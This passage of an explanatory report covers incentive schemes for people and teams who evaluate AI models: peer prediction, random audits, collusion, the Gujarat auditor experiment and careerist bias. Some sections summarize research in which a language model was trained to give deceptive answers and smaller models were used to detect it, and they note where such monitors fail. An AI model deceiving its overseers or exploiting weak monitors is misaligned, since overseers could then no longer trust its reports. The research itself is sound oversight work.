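These payments depend on the principal knowing the prior and the accuracy of the tests, and on the teams sharing its view. Suppose a team privately thinks that only 2 percent of such models are dangerous. Even after a danger result, it estimates only a 0.245 chance that its peer will report "danger". This is closer to 0.208 than to 0.304, so under the quadratic rule the team reports "safe". Miller and colleagues recommend asking evaluators for such private beliefs separately, before they examine anything.

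In Dražen Prelec's Bayesian truth serum, published in 2004, each respondent gives an answer and predicts what share of the others will give each answer. Respondents score higher for accurate predictions and for answers that turn out to be more common than the group predicted.

Suppose 100 teams test the same model. Teams whose tests indicate danger predict that about 30 teams will say "danger", and the rest predict about 21. If the model is dangerous, about 80 will say "danger", far more than anyone predicted. If it is safe, about 20 will, slightly fewer than predicted. A team whose tests indicate danger gives more weight to the possibility that the model is dangerous than the other teams do, so it expects "danger" to be the surprisingly common answer.

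Prelec's Bayesian truth serum doesn't require the principal to know the prior or the accuracy of the tests, but it does require a large group of evaluators. Later researchers adapted it to small groups, the only kind a developer is likely to have. Azrieli (2021) also points out in *Monitoring experts* that Prelec was mainly concerned with getting people to report honestly, not with getting them to do the work.

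### Agreeing without looking

Honesty is only one equilibrium of these schemes. Under the quadratic version of peer prediction, two honest teams earn about $825,000 each before the cost of testing. If both always say "safe" without testing, they earn $957,000 each and their release goes ahead, and neither can gain by changing its report alone.

With three or more teams, the principal can make each team pay what another team earns for its score, so that the payments add up to zero. The teams then can't all gain by colluding, but they also earn nothing on average for their work. Miller and colleagues suggest choosing each evaluator's peer at random after the reports are in, and sending suspicious patterns to an outside expert.

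If the teams answer many similar questions, the principal can score them so that a team giving the same answer every time earns nothing on average. Under "correlated agreement", a method that Zhang and colleagues credit to Shnayder and others in 2016, a team gains a point when it agrees with its peer on the same question and loses a point when its answer to one question matches its peer's answer to a different one. A team that always says "safe" matches its peer equally often in both cases, so its score averages zero. Honest teams agree 68 percent of the time on the same question and 64.6 percent of the time on different ones. At $1 million a point, an honest team earns an average of about $34,200 per comparison. The questions must be alike and independent of each other, and a developer that releases a few models a year has few such questions.

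The way the principal converts points into rewards also affects whether teams report honestly. Under the peer truth serum, a team gets the top score on a question when both teams say "danger". If the principal gives a bonus only for that score, a team with an honest peer wins it 7 percent of the time by reporting honestly and 23 percent of the time by always saying "danger". Zhang and colleagues found that none of the existing methods they examined stays truthful under every such bonus without strong assumptions. Using each score as the chance of winning a fixed prize solves the problem, but the reward then depends more on luck and less on effort.

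### Uses and tests

Some organizations already reward evaluators for agreeing with each other. Azrieli describes a 2013 pilot in which the US National Science Foundation had grant applicants rank each other's proposals. The foundation then adjusted the ranking of each applicant's own proposal according to how well the applicant's judgements matched the group's. On Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, an employer can give several workers the same task and pay only those whose answers match. Both arrangements encourage people to think about what others will say, so a reviewer who notices something unusual may lose by mentioning it.

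Qiu, Carroll and Allen (2026), in *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision*, studied language models in place of the teams. They gave several models the same question and used a smaller model, the "expert", to compare the answers. An answer's score was how much reading it improved the expert's prediction of another model's answer, so stating the obvious added nothing to the score. They prove that if all the participants share the same prior, no other equilibrium gives a higher score than honesty.

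They tested the method on 37,079 questions in 85 subject areas, without giving it the known answers. In one experiment they trained a model with 8 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers that determine its behaviour) to give deceptive answers, then trained it again to prefer answers with high peer-prediction scores. The second training recovered most of the lost accuracy, although the expert had only 135 million parameters. Asking a model with 7 billion parameters to judge the answers directly worked less well.

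Peer prediction detected deception best when the expert was much smaller than the models it compared. Direct judging did worse than random guessing when the deceptive models were 5 to 20 times the judge's size, while peer prediction still worked when the models were 100 times the expert's size. Qiu and colleagues explain that a weak expert can't work out the answer alone, so it relies more on what it reads, and a misleading answer harms its predictions more.

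The method was much less reliable outside technical subjects. The correlation between average score and accuracy was 0.80 in mathematics, 0.02 in the humanities and −0.56 in general knowledge. With four participants and a 7-billion-parameter expert, the scores favoured deception once two or more participants were deceptive. With a much smaller expert, the scores still favoured honesty when two were deceptive, but were mixed when three were. This seriously limits the method's use with evaluators who all want the same release, since most of them could easily be dishonest.

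### Contracts for several experts

Azrieli studies the cheapest way to get experts to work when the principal never learns the truth. In his model there are two possible states, the experts have no stake in the decision, and greater effort makes a correct finding more likely. The cheapest contract pays an expert only when all the experts report the same finding.

In the running example, this is the kinked rule again. The prizes must rise to about $2.25 million for agreeing on "danger" and $673,000 for agreeing on "safe" to make a $50,000 test worthwhile. Each team then earns $568,000 on average. If the principal could see the truth and pay for correct reports, the cheapest contract would cost about $133,000 per team. A more accurate peer narrows the difference. If the other team's test were right 95 percent of the time, the average payment would fall to $218,000.

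Azrieli also finds that several mediocre experts are a poor substitute for one good one. A pair of experts, one right seven-eighths of the time and the other five-eighths, is more useful to any decision-maker than a pair who are each right three-quarters of the time. The best contract therefore often pays experts unequally, even if they are equally able.

In an earlier version of the paper, Azrieli (2019) notes that every contract of this kind has an equilibrium in which nobody works. He argues that experts may still prefer to investigate, because they can coordinate on the truth. If two people must give the same answer without talking, and neither answer stands out, each can look at the facts and expect the other to do so too. This argument is weak for a dangerous capability with a prior of 0.05, because "safe" already stands out as the likely answer and the one everyone at the company would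 like to hear.

Gromb and Martimort add the possibility that the principal is dishonest too. In their model, the principal rejects a project unless two separate tests are both favourable, and it learns the truth only if it goes ahead. It can hire one expert to run both tests or two experts to run one each. The table applies their formulas to an example project that is as likely to succeed as to fail, with tests that cost $50,000 each and are right 80 percent of the time.

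| Arrangement | Experts' total surplus over the cost of their work |
|---|---|
| Two experts, no collusion | $208,000 |
| Two experts, each of whom might take a bribe from the principal | $333,000 |
| Two experts who might both skip the tests and give prearranged answers | $521,000 |
| One expert runs both tests | $1,000,000 |
| Two experts who can share findings and coordinate reports, and might also take bribes | $1,667,000 |

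Having one expert run both tests is expensive because he needs an extra reward to run the second. A second result that confirms the first leaves his report unchanged, and one that contradicts it returns him to his starting belief, where the ordinary contract pays him equally well for either report. With two experts, the principal can check an unfavourable report against the other expert's, which saves money because the principal never learns the truth about a rejected project.

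But if a contract punishes disagreement, the principal has a reason to create it. When both experts report bad news, the principal owes them both money. It can bribe one to report good news instead, which voids the other's payment without changing the decision, since one bad report is enough for a rejection. Publishing both reports prevents this, because the principal can't change them afterwards. To stop the experts from colluding with each other, the principal has to control their communication. If it can't prevent either kind of collusion, hiring one expert is cheaper than hiring two.

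The ranking changes if the principal has any chance, however small, of learning the truth about a rejected project. The principal can then reward each expert for being right and ignore the other's report, so the experts gain nothing by colluding. This is one reason to check a sample of reports against the truth.

### Opposed advocates

All these schemes are meant to make both evaluators neutral. *Advocates* (1999), by Mathias Dewatripont and Jean Tirole, argues for the opposite. The principal hires two people to argue for opposite decisions and pays them according to the decision made. As Azrieli describes the model, each advocate looks into a different aspect of the problem, so the principal would learn nothing by comparing their reports. The scheme relies instead on hard evidence, which an advocate can present only after finding it.

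An example shows why two advocates can do what one investigator can't. Suppose there are two searches, one for evidence of danger and one for evidence that the safeguards work. Each costs $50,000 and succeeds half the time, independently of the other. If the principal sees only evidence of danger, it holds the model back. If it sees only evidence of safety, it releases the model widely. If it sees both or neither, it chooses a limited release.

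An advocate for holding back earns $200,000 if the decision is to hold. He wins a quarter of the time if he searches for evidence and never if he doesn't, so his expected pay just covers his effort. The same is true of the advocate for wide release. A single investigator could instead earn a prize whenever the evidence leads to either of these clear decisions. With one search, he wins half the time. With two, he wins only when exactly one succeeds, which also happens half the time. Because the second search doesn't improve his chance of winning, no prize is large enough to make it worthwhile, unless he plans to hide one of the findings when both searches succeed.

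Advocacy is attractive for an AI developer because it doesn't require anyone to give up a stake. The team that gains from release can argue for it, and the developer can pay a second team when a demonstrated attack leads to a hold. The second team has no reason to mention evidence of safety, but the first team does.

The arrangement works less well for findings that nobody can demonstrate, such as a thorough search that found nothing. If the attackers present nothing, the principal also has to infer whether they found nothing or decided that the prize wasn't worth the work.

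### Two teams with one employer

Two internal teams often use the same test questions, the same software and the same notes on how earlier models behaved, so their errors are not independent. Suppose each team's test is right 80 percent of the time. If the errors were independent, two "safe" results would lower the probability of danger from 0.05 to 0.003. If the teams are in effect running the same test, the second result adds no information, and the probability falls only to 0.013. A principal who wrongly assumes the errors are independent therefore understates the probability of danger by a factor of about four.

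Shared tools also undermine the payments, because correlated agreement defeats constant answers but not answers that both teams copy from the same source. Suppose both teams have a quick script that flags 23 percent of models, and its results are unrelated to danger. If both report what the script shows, their answers always agree on the same question and agree 64.6 percent of the time on different ones. Correlated agreement then pays each team about $354,000 per comparison, ten times what honest testing earns.

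Miller and colleagues discuss a related problem, which Canice Prendergast analyzed in 1993. An employee who has some idea of what the boss thinks, and whose pay depends on matching the boss's opinion, becomes partly a "yes man". Miller and colleagues suggest asking evaluators to report each thing they know separately. A developer could apply this by recording the script's results first and paying the teams only for what their reports add. It would have to do the same for every other source the teams share, including rumours about what management expects.

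A common employer also makes collusion easier. The teams can meet to agree on their answers, and if both gain from a release, they can collude without meeting because each can guess that the other will say "safe". Their manager may also see both reports and ask for revisions before the board sees either. The developer can reduce these problems by giving the teams different tools and having each send its report directly to the board before the teams talk to each other. A second team can still catch the first one's carelessness or an attack it missed. But if both teams have the same reason to hide a danger, the principal needs a comparison with someone who doesn't have that reason, such as an outside reviewer of the developer's risk report.

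## Random checks on evaluators, and collusion with those they judge

Having an outside reviewer repeat a team's tests on every model is expensive. The principal can instead have the reviewer check a random sample of reports and penalize the team heavily if the reviewer finds a false one.

Suppose the reviewer checks each report with probability q, a check exposes a false report with probability d, and the team then loses F. A team that lies to get its model released gains the stake B and expects to lose qdF. An honest team gains and loses nothing. Lying therefore doesn't pay if

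qdF ≥ B

If q is 0.1 and d is 0.5, a lie leads to a penalty one time in twenty. If B is $100,000, the penalty must then be at least $2 million, which can include taking back the $100,000.

*AI Alignment via Incentives and Correction* (Agarwal, Lin and colleagues, 2026) traces this idea to a 1968 paper in which Gary Becker treated crime as a calculation that weighs the gain against the chance of detection and the severity of the punishment. The condition seems to favour rare checks and heavy penalties, because checking costs more than threatening a penalty. The table assumes a check costs $300,000 and d is 0.5.

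| Share of reports checked | Penalty needed | Average cost of checks per report |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | $200,000 | $300,000 |
| 40% | $500,000 | $120,000 |
| 10% | $2 million | $30,000 |
| 1% | $20 million | $3,000 |

The principal can do better by checking only reports that favour release, since the team has no reason to lie when it advises against release. If half of all reports favour release, the same number of checks that covered a tenth of all reports will cover a fifth of the favourable ones, and the necessary penalty falls to $1 million.

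Mistaken accusations further raise the penalty needed to deter lying. If one in ten checks of honest reports wrongly finds a lie, lying raises the chance of a penalty by only q(0.5 − 0.1). In the original example, F then has to be $2.5 million, and an honest team expects to lose $25,000 on every report.

A false report is also hard to define when the report is a probability. A team that honestly reports 0.05 will sometimes be wrong, so the reviewer has to look for proof of dishonesty, such as tests the team claimed to have run but didn't. A team that ran every test and then wrote 0.15 instead of 0.3 leaves little proof. If a check exposes this kind of lie only 2 percent of the time, the penalty needed at q = 0.1 is $50 million.

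### Pay that the principal can take back

No team of engineers can pay $50 million, or even $2 million. If the most a team can lose is $200,000 in savings, the principal must check every report, even if checking exposes half of all lies.

The principal can raise this limit by holding back part of the team's pay. If it withholds $300,000 a year and pays each instalment four years later, it will be holding $1.2 million after four years. The team can now lose $1.4 million, so the principal needs to check only one report in seven. The delay also leaves more time for evidence of a lie to emerge.

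The principal has to pay interest or a higher salary to compensate the team for waiting, because at a discount rate of 10 percent, $300,000 due in four years is worth about $205,000 today. The fund also starts empty, so new evaluators need more frequent checks than established ones. The developer's shares are a poor form of deferred pay because a release may raise their value, which increases the team's stake in the release along with the penalty.

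A well-paid job has a similar effect, since an evaluator dismissed for lying loses the extra pay he would have earned over what he could get elsewhere. Organizations can also be penalized. For example, regulators require more capital from a bank whose risk forecasts fail too often.

The principal should promise any forfeited pay to a third party, as with the sum set aside for testers and repairers, so that the principal gains nothing by accusing an honest team.

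### Heavier penalties and idle checkers

So far the reviewer has checked reports as instructed. Suppose she instead decides each time whether to check. Checking costs her $20,000 in effort, and she earns $400,000 for exposing a lie. If no team ever lied, she would stop checking, but then every team would lie.

Expectations are stable only if they leave both sides indifferent. The principal is indifferent between checking and not checking when 10 percent of reports are false, since a check then earns her 0.1 × 0.5 × $400,000, or $20,000. With the penalty F at $2 million, the teams are indifferent between lying and reporting honestly when she checks 10 percent of reports. If she doubles F to $4 million, she checks only 5 percent of reports, and 10 percent are still false.

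Agarwal and colleagues derive this result for a language model that answers questions and a second model that decides whether to audit the answers. They also find that training doesn't reliably settle at the point of indifference, so their method keeps adjusting both models' rewards. On programming problems, it reduced false answers by up to 52 percent compared with the best alternative they tried. This is limited evidence about people, because a model in training can adapt over many rounds, while an evaluator may see only a few checks in a career.

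A principal can avoid the problem by announcing q in advance and using a lottery to choose which reports to check. The reviewer then cannot choose when to check, though she can still check carelessly.

### When the reviewer and the team collude

A reviewer who finds proof of a lie can offer to hide it for a bribe. Jean Tirole introduced the standard analysis of this problem in 1986, with a principal, a supervisor and a worker. The supervisor may find evidence about the worker, and the worker can pay the supervisor to hide it. *Monitoring and Collusion with “Soft” Information* (1999) summarizes Tirole's finding that a supervisor can still be worth employing if he can hide evidence but not forge it, and if side payments are costly to make.

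For example, suppose a team would lose $2 million if the reviewer exposed it. The team would pay up to that amount for the reviewer's silence, so the principal would have to offer the reviewer at least $2 million for the evidence. If each dollar the team spends on a bribe is worth only 30 cents to the reviewer, an offer of $600,000 is enough.

Rather than cash, colleagues who collude usually exchange favours, such as a good word with a manager or leniency when their roles are reversed. Some favours burden the giver more than they benefit the recipient, which helps the principal by making collusion less attractive. But putting in a good word takes little effort and may lead to a promotion, so collusion inside a company can be easy.

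The two sides can also make their deal before the evaluator has found anything to hide. In Bac and Kucuksenel (2006), *Two Types of Collusion in a Model of Hierarchical Agency*, the worker pays the supervisor not to monitor him. They show that the principal can ignore such deals if supervision is cheap and likely to produce information. Otherwise the deals are a serious problem, because a supervisor who never looked has no hidden evidence for anyone else to find.

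### A cheap reviewer and an incorruptible one

Kofman and Lawarree (1993), in *Collusion in Hierarchical Agency*, study shareholders who use audits to deal with a manager who knows more than they do. In their model, an internal auditor costs the shareholders nothing but may collude with the manager, while an external auditor is costly but never colludes. A much simpler version of this choice, using the running example, shows when to use each.

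Suppose an internal reviewer examines every report for free. She finds damaging evidence against half of all false reports and a tenth of honest ones, so lying raises the chance of a penalty by 40 percentage points. A penalty of $250,000 is then enough to deter a lie. A team facing that penalty would pay the reviewer up to $250,000 to stay silent, so the principal offers her $250,000 for the evidence.

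Nobody lies under this contract, but she still finds damaging evidence about one honest report in ten. Her reward therefore costs the principal an average of $25,000 per report. (The fines cost it nothing overall, because it can return them to the teams as salary.)

A heavier penalty doesn't save any money. With a $2 million penalty, she needs to review only one report in eight, but her reward must also rise to $2 million, so the average cost is still $25,000. Kofman and Lawarree point out more generally that a heavier punishment raises the bribe the manager may offer, and with it the cost of preventing collusion. In their model, the strongest possible deterrence is therefore not the best policy, even with no limit on punishments.

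They also find that auditors are useful only if they have good information and the manager can lose a lot. In the example, a reviewer who found evidence against 30 percent of honest reports would cost $150,000 per report.

Heavier penalties save money when the outside auditor can't be bribed. Suppose he charges $300,000 to repeat the tests, exposes half of all false reports and never accuses an honest team. If a team caught making a false report loses $2 million, he checks a tenth of reports, at an average cost of $30,000 per report. If the team can lose only $250,000, he must check 80 percent of reports to keep the expected penalty the same, which raises the average cost to $240,000.

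The principal can also use the outside auditor to keep the internal reviewer honest. The auditor checks a random quarter of the reports she has cleared, charging $60,000 per report to read her records. If she hid evidence, he has an 80 percent chance of finding it. If he finds some, the team pays its $250,000 and she forfeits $1 million in deferred pay.

A bribe now has a 20 percent chance of being discovered. The evaluator's silence is worth only $200,000 to the team, because the team may have to pay the penalty even if she stays silent. She expects to lose $200,000 by staying silent, so the team can't offer her more than she would lose, and the principal no longer needs to reward her for evidence. She clears 90 percent of honest reports, so the outside checks cost an average of $13,500 per report.

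| Arrangement | Most the team can lose | Average cost per report |
|---|---|---|
| Outside auditor repeats the tests on 80% of reports | $250,000 | $240,000 |
| Outside auditor repeats the tests on 10% of reports | $2 million | $30,000 |
| Internal reviewer, rewarded for evidence | $250,000 | $25,000 |
| Internal reviewer, with outside checks on 25% of the reports she clears | $250,000 | $13,500 |

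Random outside checks are worthwhile here as long as each costs less than about $111,000. Kofman and Lawarree likewise conclude that the best contract may include random external audits.

The principal could also tolerate some collusion. Kofman and Lawarree (1996), in *On the optimality of allowing collusion*, suppose that some auditors are honest and others are not, and that the principal can't tell them apart. Deterring collusion then means rewarding every auditor for refusing bribes, including those who would have refused anyway. If one internal reviewer in ten would keep quiet as a favour, the principal can drop the reward and deter lying just as well by raising the penalty for it from $250,000 to about $278,000. If half would keep quiet, the penalty must be $500,000.

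Vafaï (2015), in *La collusion dans les firmes*, reaches the stricter conclusion that when the principal may also collude with the supervisor, the best policy is to deter every form of collusion. An AI developer faces a similar risk when its managers want a release, because they can press a reviewer to stay silent without help from the team under review.

### Environmental auditors in Gujarat

The outside auditor in these examples never colludes, but a real one may depend on the company he audits to hire him again. In *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013) tested a way to remove that dependence in Gujarat, India.

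Since 1996, Gujarat had required its more polluting factories to hire an auditor to measure their emissions three times a year and report to the state regulator. Auditors could lose their licences for false reports, and no firm could audit the same plant for more than three years in a row. But the plants chose and paid their auditors. They paid about $480 on average, while a proper audit of a typical textile plant would have cost roughly $800, which suggests that many auditors weren't taking all the measurements.

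The experiment covered 473 plants around the cities of Ahmedabad and Surat in 2009 and 2010. The researchers randomly chose 233 plants for a new system and left the other 240 under the old one. The new system had four parts:

- The researchers assigned auditors to plants at random.
- A central fund paid the auditors a fixed fee of about $900, enough to cover the work.
- Engineering colleges repeated a random 20 percent of the auditors' readings, usually within a couple of weeks and without warning.
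- In the second year, pay also depended on how closely an auditor's readings matched the repeat readings. The most accurate half of auditors earned $1,050 per audit, the next quarter $800 and the least accurate quarter $700.

Late in the second year, the colleges also repeated readings at some plants under the old system. Auditors there were telling the lie that the running example predicts, by reporting pollution just under the threshold. For airborne particles, auditors placed 73 percent of plants between 75 and 100 percent of the legal limit, while the repeat readings placed only 19 percent there. The repeat readings put 59 percent of these plants over the limit, but auditors had reported only 7 percent over it.

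| Result | Old system | New system |
|---|---|---|
| Auditors' particle readings just under the limit | 73% | 39% |
| Repeat particle readings just under the limit | 19% | 14% |
| Readings of all pollutants falsely reported as within the limit | 29% | about 5% |

The new system reduced false reports of compliance by about 80 percent, though auditors still reported too many readings just under the limit. Several audit firms worked under both systems at once and reported more violations under the new one, so the improvement wasn't simply due to better auditors joining the new system.

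Plants under the new system also polluted less. About six months after the last audits, their average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower than that of plants under the old system. Most of the reduction was in water pollution, and the effect on air pollution was too small to distinguish from chance. A few extremely dirty plants under the old system account for part of the difference. When Duflo and colleagues limited the influence of the most extreme readings, the effect fell to between 0.11 and 0.14 standard deviations.

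Only the dirtiest plants cleaned up much in response to honest reports, and the share of readings within the limit barely changed. This is probably because the regulator was much less likely to act on smaller violations. It threatened to close plants or cut off their utilities in over 70 percent of cases where pollution was more than ten times the limit, but in less than 10 percent of cases where it was less than one and a half times the limit.

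The experiment cannot separate the effects of the new system's parts, because every plant under that system got all of them. Duflo and colleagues argue that the parts depend on each other. If plants still chose their auditors, auditors would still benefit from a reputation for leniency, even with repeat readings. If nobody repeated the readings, auditors could pocket the higher fee or share it with the plant.

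The evidence on paying auditors for accuracy is weaker. The pollution reported under the new system fell during the first year, then jumped by about 0.26 standard deviations when the bonuses began, with no similar jump under the old system. But the researchers didn't assign the bonuses at random, so this comparison assumes that nothing else changed at the same time.

The results also don't show that the deterrence condition was met. In the first year the researchers announced no penalty for inaccuracy, yet auditors reported more pollution than under the old system. Random assignment and central payment had removed much of their reason to lie, so even a small expected penalty might have been enough. The auditors may also have feared losing future work. Gary Becker and George Stigler argued in 1974 that higher pay makes people less corrupt if someone supervises them, and the higher fee gave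 these auditors more to lose.

Duflo and colleagues tentatively estimate the gross cost of the new system at $1,300 per plant and its benefits at $7,300. They warn that the effects might weaken if auditors eventually colluded with the people who repeated their readings. An AI developer could copy the repeat tests and the pay for accuracy, but it can't assign its own employees at random to rival companies. Repeating a measurement is also much less conclusive for a dangerous capability than for smoke.

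### Who checks the checker

The Gujarat auditors earned bonuses for accuracy, whether the plant was clean or dirty. A government could instead pay a bounty for each violation found. In *Both Eyes Open*, Bova, Di Stefano and Han (2023) use a model of private regulators for AI companies to explain why bounties can fail. In the model, the law requires each company to submit to a regulator, which can either invest in good detection methods or save the money. The companies see which it has done before deciding whether to develop their systems safely.

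Suppose good methods cost a regulator 1 unit and the government pays it 1.2 for catching unsafe behaviour. If the companies behave safely whenever the regulator has good methods, a regulator that invests in them catches nobody and loses 1. A regulator with poor methods loses nothing, so no regulator invests in good ones, and the companies stay unsafe.

Under the scheme Bova and colleagues call vigilant incentives, the government pays every regulator 1.2 but takes the money back from any that fail to detect unsafe behaviour. A regulator with good methods now deters the companies and keeps 0.2 after its costs. One with poor methods encourages unsafe behaviour, fails to detect it and ends up with nothing.

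They also simulated populations of 50 regulators and 50 companies that tend to imitate their more successful peers. Regulators stopped investing under bounties, but many invested under vigilant incentives when society would benefit from safer behaviour. Even then, some became complacent once companies behaved safely.

The scheme gives regulators too little incentive to use good methods when companies will be unsafe whatever the regulator does. In the model, a regulator in this situation keeps its payment only if it catches both of two competing companies. If good methods catch each with probability 0.6, the regulator catches both 36 percent of the time, so a payment of 1.2 doesn't cover the cost of using them. Bova and colleagues see some merit in this, because regulators don't waste effort or slow down innovation where they can't deter anyone. They accept that larger payments are justified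 if an accident would do great harm to outsiders. In this example, the payment would have to be at least 2.8 to cover the cost.

A more serious limitation is the assumption that the government always discovers what the regulator missed. If it discovers a failure only with probability m, a careless regulator keeps its payment the rest of the time, so the payment must be at least 1/m times the cost of good methods, or ten times that cost when m is 0.1. This is the same deterrence condition as before, with the government checking the regulator.

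The model also leaves out collusion, although Bova and colleagues warn that companies could reward regulators for approving their systems and that these rewards might outweigh anything the government offers. Their evidence for vigilant incentives comes from theory and simulation. The Gujarat experiment gives some support to paying auditors for accuracy, but it took place over a decade earlier and didn't compare such payments with bounties.

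For an internal team, a vigilance payment would be a regular bonus that the developer takes back if someone later proves that the team missed a danger it should have found. A bounty for each danger found would pay the team less and less as the developer's models became safer. It would also give the team a reason to exaggerate dangers, which is another objection Bova and colleagues raise to bounties.

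Somebody has to find out what an evaluation team missed, and that person may need checking too. One way to end this chain is to test the team on a case where the principal already knows the answer. Duflo and colleagues cite a 2012 paper by David Rahman, who proposed that the principal secretly change something at random and see whether the monitor reports the change. A board could have outsiders train a dangerous capability into a copy of a model, then give it to the team as an ordinary candidate for release. A team that cleared the copy would lose its bonus, and the board wouldn't have to wait for an accident to discover the failure. The team must not be able to tell the copy from a real candidate, though, or it will work hard only on the copy.

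## Careers, loyalty and unconscious bias

Few evaluators work under a scoring rule or a formal penalty. In a survey of research on incentives in firms, Prendergast (1999) explains that employers seldom write explicit contracts for complex jobs, because employees would neglect whatever the contract left out. Employers commonly rely on a superior's opinion instead. An internal team's promotions and pay rises therefore depend on what a manager thinks of its work, even if the team gains nothing from a release.

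### Agreeing with the manager

A manager who never learns whether a model was dangerous still wants to know whether the team worked hard. She usually has a rough opinion of the model, and a careful report is more likely than a careless one to come close to that opinion, so she can encourage effort by rewarding reports that agree with her. But *A Theory of "Yes Men"* (Prendergast, 1993) shows that such rewards also encourage evaluators to report what they think she believes.

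Suppose the team's reward falls with the square of the gap between its report and the manager's opinion, so it does best by reporting the average it expects for her opinion. From its tests, the team believes the probability of danger is 0.3. If it knew nothing about her opinion, it would expect that to average 0.3 too, and would report 0.3. But it hears from a source it thinks is right half the time that she puts the risk at 0.05. It now expects her opinion to average 0.5 × 0.05 + 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.175, so it reports 0.175, which is below the release threshold of 0.2. Its report would be below the threshold whenever it considered the source more than 40 percent reliable.

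The manager can't simply correct for this, because a report of 0.175 might come from a team that believes 0.3 and half trusts a rumour, or from one that believes 0.175 and has heard nothing.

Prendergast concludes that a firm may do better to give up incentive pay. Doing so keeps employees honest but gives them less reason to work. He also expects firms that face this trade-off to centralize more decisions.

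In this model, a manager should hide her opinion until the report is in. The blog post *Why Yes Men* objects that real managers with yes men usually make their opinions plain. One explanation it offers is that their own bosses judge them the same way, so a manager whose staff disagree with her looks incompetent. A board that treats agreement between a manager and her team as a sign of quality gives them both a reason to agree. This is another reason to have the team put its advice in writing first.

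Some employees have the opposite motive. Kim and Ryu argue in *Yes-Men and No-Men* that when only the employee knows how accurate his information is, he may defy an instruction so that he appears capable.

### Wanting to look competent

A team may also care about its reputation for good testing. Ottaviani and Sørensen (2006), in *Reputational cheap talk*, study an expert who only wants to seem well informed. The principal hears the expert's report, later learns the truth, and uses both to judge the expert's ability. This often fails to reward honesty, although it seems that it should.

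Suppose a good team's test is right 95 percent of the time and a poor team's test is right 65 percent of the time. Nobody, including the team, knows which kind it is, and the two kinds are equally likely. If the principal takes reports at face value, a report that proves correct raises her probability that the team is good from 50 to 59 percent. A report that proves wrong lowers it to 12.5 percent. The team therefore wants to give whichever answer is more likely to prove correct, even if its own test gave the opposite answer.

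The table shows what happens to a team whose test has just indicated danger. The last two columns give the average probability that the team can expect the principal to assign to its being good.

| Probability of danger before the test | Probability after the test | Reputation if the team reports "danger" | Reputation if it reports "safe" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.17 | 21% | 51% |
| 0.16 | 0.43 | 33% | 39% |
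| 0.30 | 0.63 | 42% | 30% |

With a starting probability of 0.16, the team hides a result that should stop the release. Given the earlier figures for the principal's losses, releasing a model with a 0.43 probability of danger costs about $11.6 million more, on average, than holding it back. In Ottaviani and Sørensen's version with two possible findings, honesty is stable only if the starting probability lies between 1 − a and a, where a is the average accuracy of the test. Here the range is 0.2 to 0.8. When danger is rare, honesty is therefore stable only if the test is very accurate, and the same accuracy problem arises when paying two teams for agreement.

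The incentive is the same if the principal never learns the truth about models she holds back. She then has to judge the team by its warning alone, and a warning counts against the team because poor teams raise more false alarms.

Ottaviani and Sørensen prove that when findings can take many values, complete honesty is impossible except in very special cases. The expert can convey only coarse messages, as in Crawford and Sobel's game, even though this expert has no stake in the decision. In their main examples, experts lean towards what everyone already expected, because an extreme forecast suggests poor information. Hiring several experts with independent findings does not change each one's incentives. Experts who know that they are good shade their findings less, and if the principal expects them to state their final beliefs, they exaggerate.

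In *Looking into Crystal Balls*, Meloso, Nunnari and Ottaviani (2022) tested the theory in a laboratory, using balls with a coloured shell and a hidden coloured core. Each ball came from either an informative urn, where every shell matched its core, or an uninformative one, where the shell's colour did not predict the core's. The reporter saw the shell and sent a message to the evaluator, who then saw the core. Reporters earned more if the evaluator thought the ball came from the informative urn, and they could report an orange shell as blue.

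When eight cores in ten were blue, an orange shell meant only a three in seven chance of an orange core, so a reporter who saw one had an incentive to misreport it if the evaluator trusted the reports. When six in ten were blue, the chance was two in three, and honesty could be an equilibrium. Reporters often misreported in both cases, although less often in the second, where the core was harder to guess. In the second case, they learned to be honest when they faced a computer that treated every report as honest. In experiments on Crawford and Sobel's game, by contrast, people were more honest than the theory predicts.

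Andrea Prat finds that experts can become conformist when the principal sees their actions, but not when the principal sees the consequences. By this reasoning, a yearly review that rates a team's recommendations before anyone knows how they turned out may encourage the team to give the expected answer.

### Wanting to look unbiased

An unbiased evaluator may also misreport to avoid a reputation for bias. *Political Correctness* (Morris, 2001) studies an adviser who wants exactly what the decision-maker wants, but whom the decision-maker suspects of always favouring one decision.

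For example, a manager might suspect that an evaluator is an alarmist who would warn about every model. Suppose a model is equally likely to be dangerous or safe before testing, and the evaluator's test is right 80 percent of the time. If the manager is sure that she reports her results honestly, a warning raises his estimate of the probability of danger from 50 to 80 percent. If he thinks there is an even chance that she is an alarmist, a warning raises it only to 60 percent.

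An evaluator who expects to give important warnings in future wants to protect her reputation. Each warning damages it, even one that proves correct, because alarmists warn more often than honest evaluators do. She may then say "safe" after a test that indicates danger. Morris proves that if she cares enough about later decisions compared with the present one, her reports convey no information. This can happen even if she doesn't care about her career and only wants her honest advice to count next time.

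The direction of the distortion depends on what the audience suspects. If a regulator thinks that a developer's staff favour release, an honest evaluator could respond by warning too often.

Morris also finds that judging advisers by their past advice restrains biased advisers and helps the decision-maker identify them, and that these benefits can outweigh the loss of honest advice. Chen and Ishida (2015), in *Careerist experts and political incorrectness*, add that in some circumstances an unbiased expert takes the unpopular position for the sake of reputation.

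### Bias that the evaluator does not notice

In all these models, the evaluator knows what the tests showed and chooses what to report. But people can also come to believe the convenient answer. In *Conflicts of Interest and the Case of Auditor Independence*, Moore, Tetlock and colleagues (2006) explain this with "moral seduction theory", which holds that professionals are often unaware of how far conflicts of interest have compromised them.

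Moore, Tanlu and Bazerman (2010), in *Conflict of interest and the intrusion of bias*, gave 139 auditors from one of the four largest American accounting firms five invented problems that had no clear solution under accounting rules. Nine auditors later withdrew their answers. The researchers told half the auditors that the company in question had hired them, and the other half that they were working for an outside investor.

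Auditors in the first group approved the company's accounts 29 percent of the time, compared with 21 percent in the second, a difference unlikely to be due to chance (p = 0.037). This happened even though nobody stood to gain from an approval and the consent form had mentioned bias. The participants had also recently come from Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that shut down after a conviction for obstructing justice, so they had reason to be careful.

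The auditors might still have knowingly given the answer that their supposed client wanted. Moore and colleagues therefore ran two more experiments, each with 112 people recruited through newspapers and campus flyers. Each group of four had a buyer and a seller of a company, and an agent for each. The agents first gave advice that both sides could see. They then gave the researchers a private valuation, which they were told to make as impartial as possible. Agents earned an extra $3 if their valuation was within $3 million of the $14 million at which a panel of eight professors had valued the company.

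| What the researchers varied | Average private valuation by buyers' agents | Average private valuation by sellers' agents |
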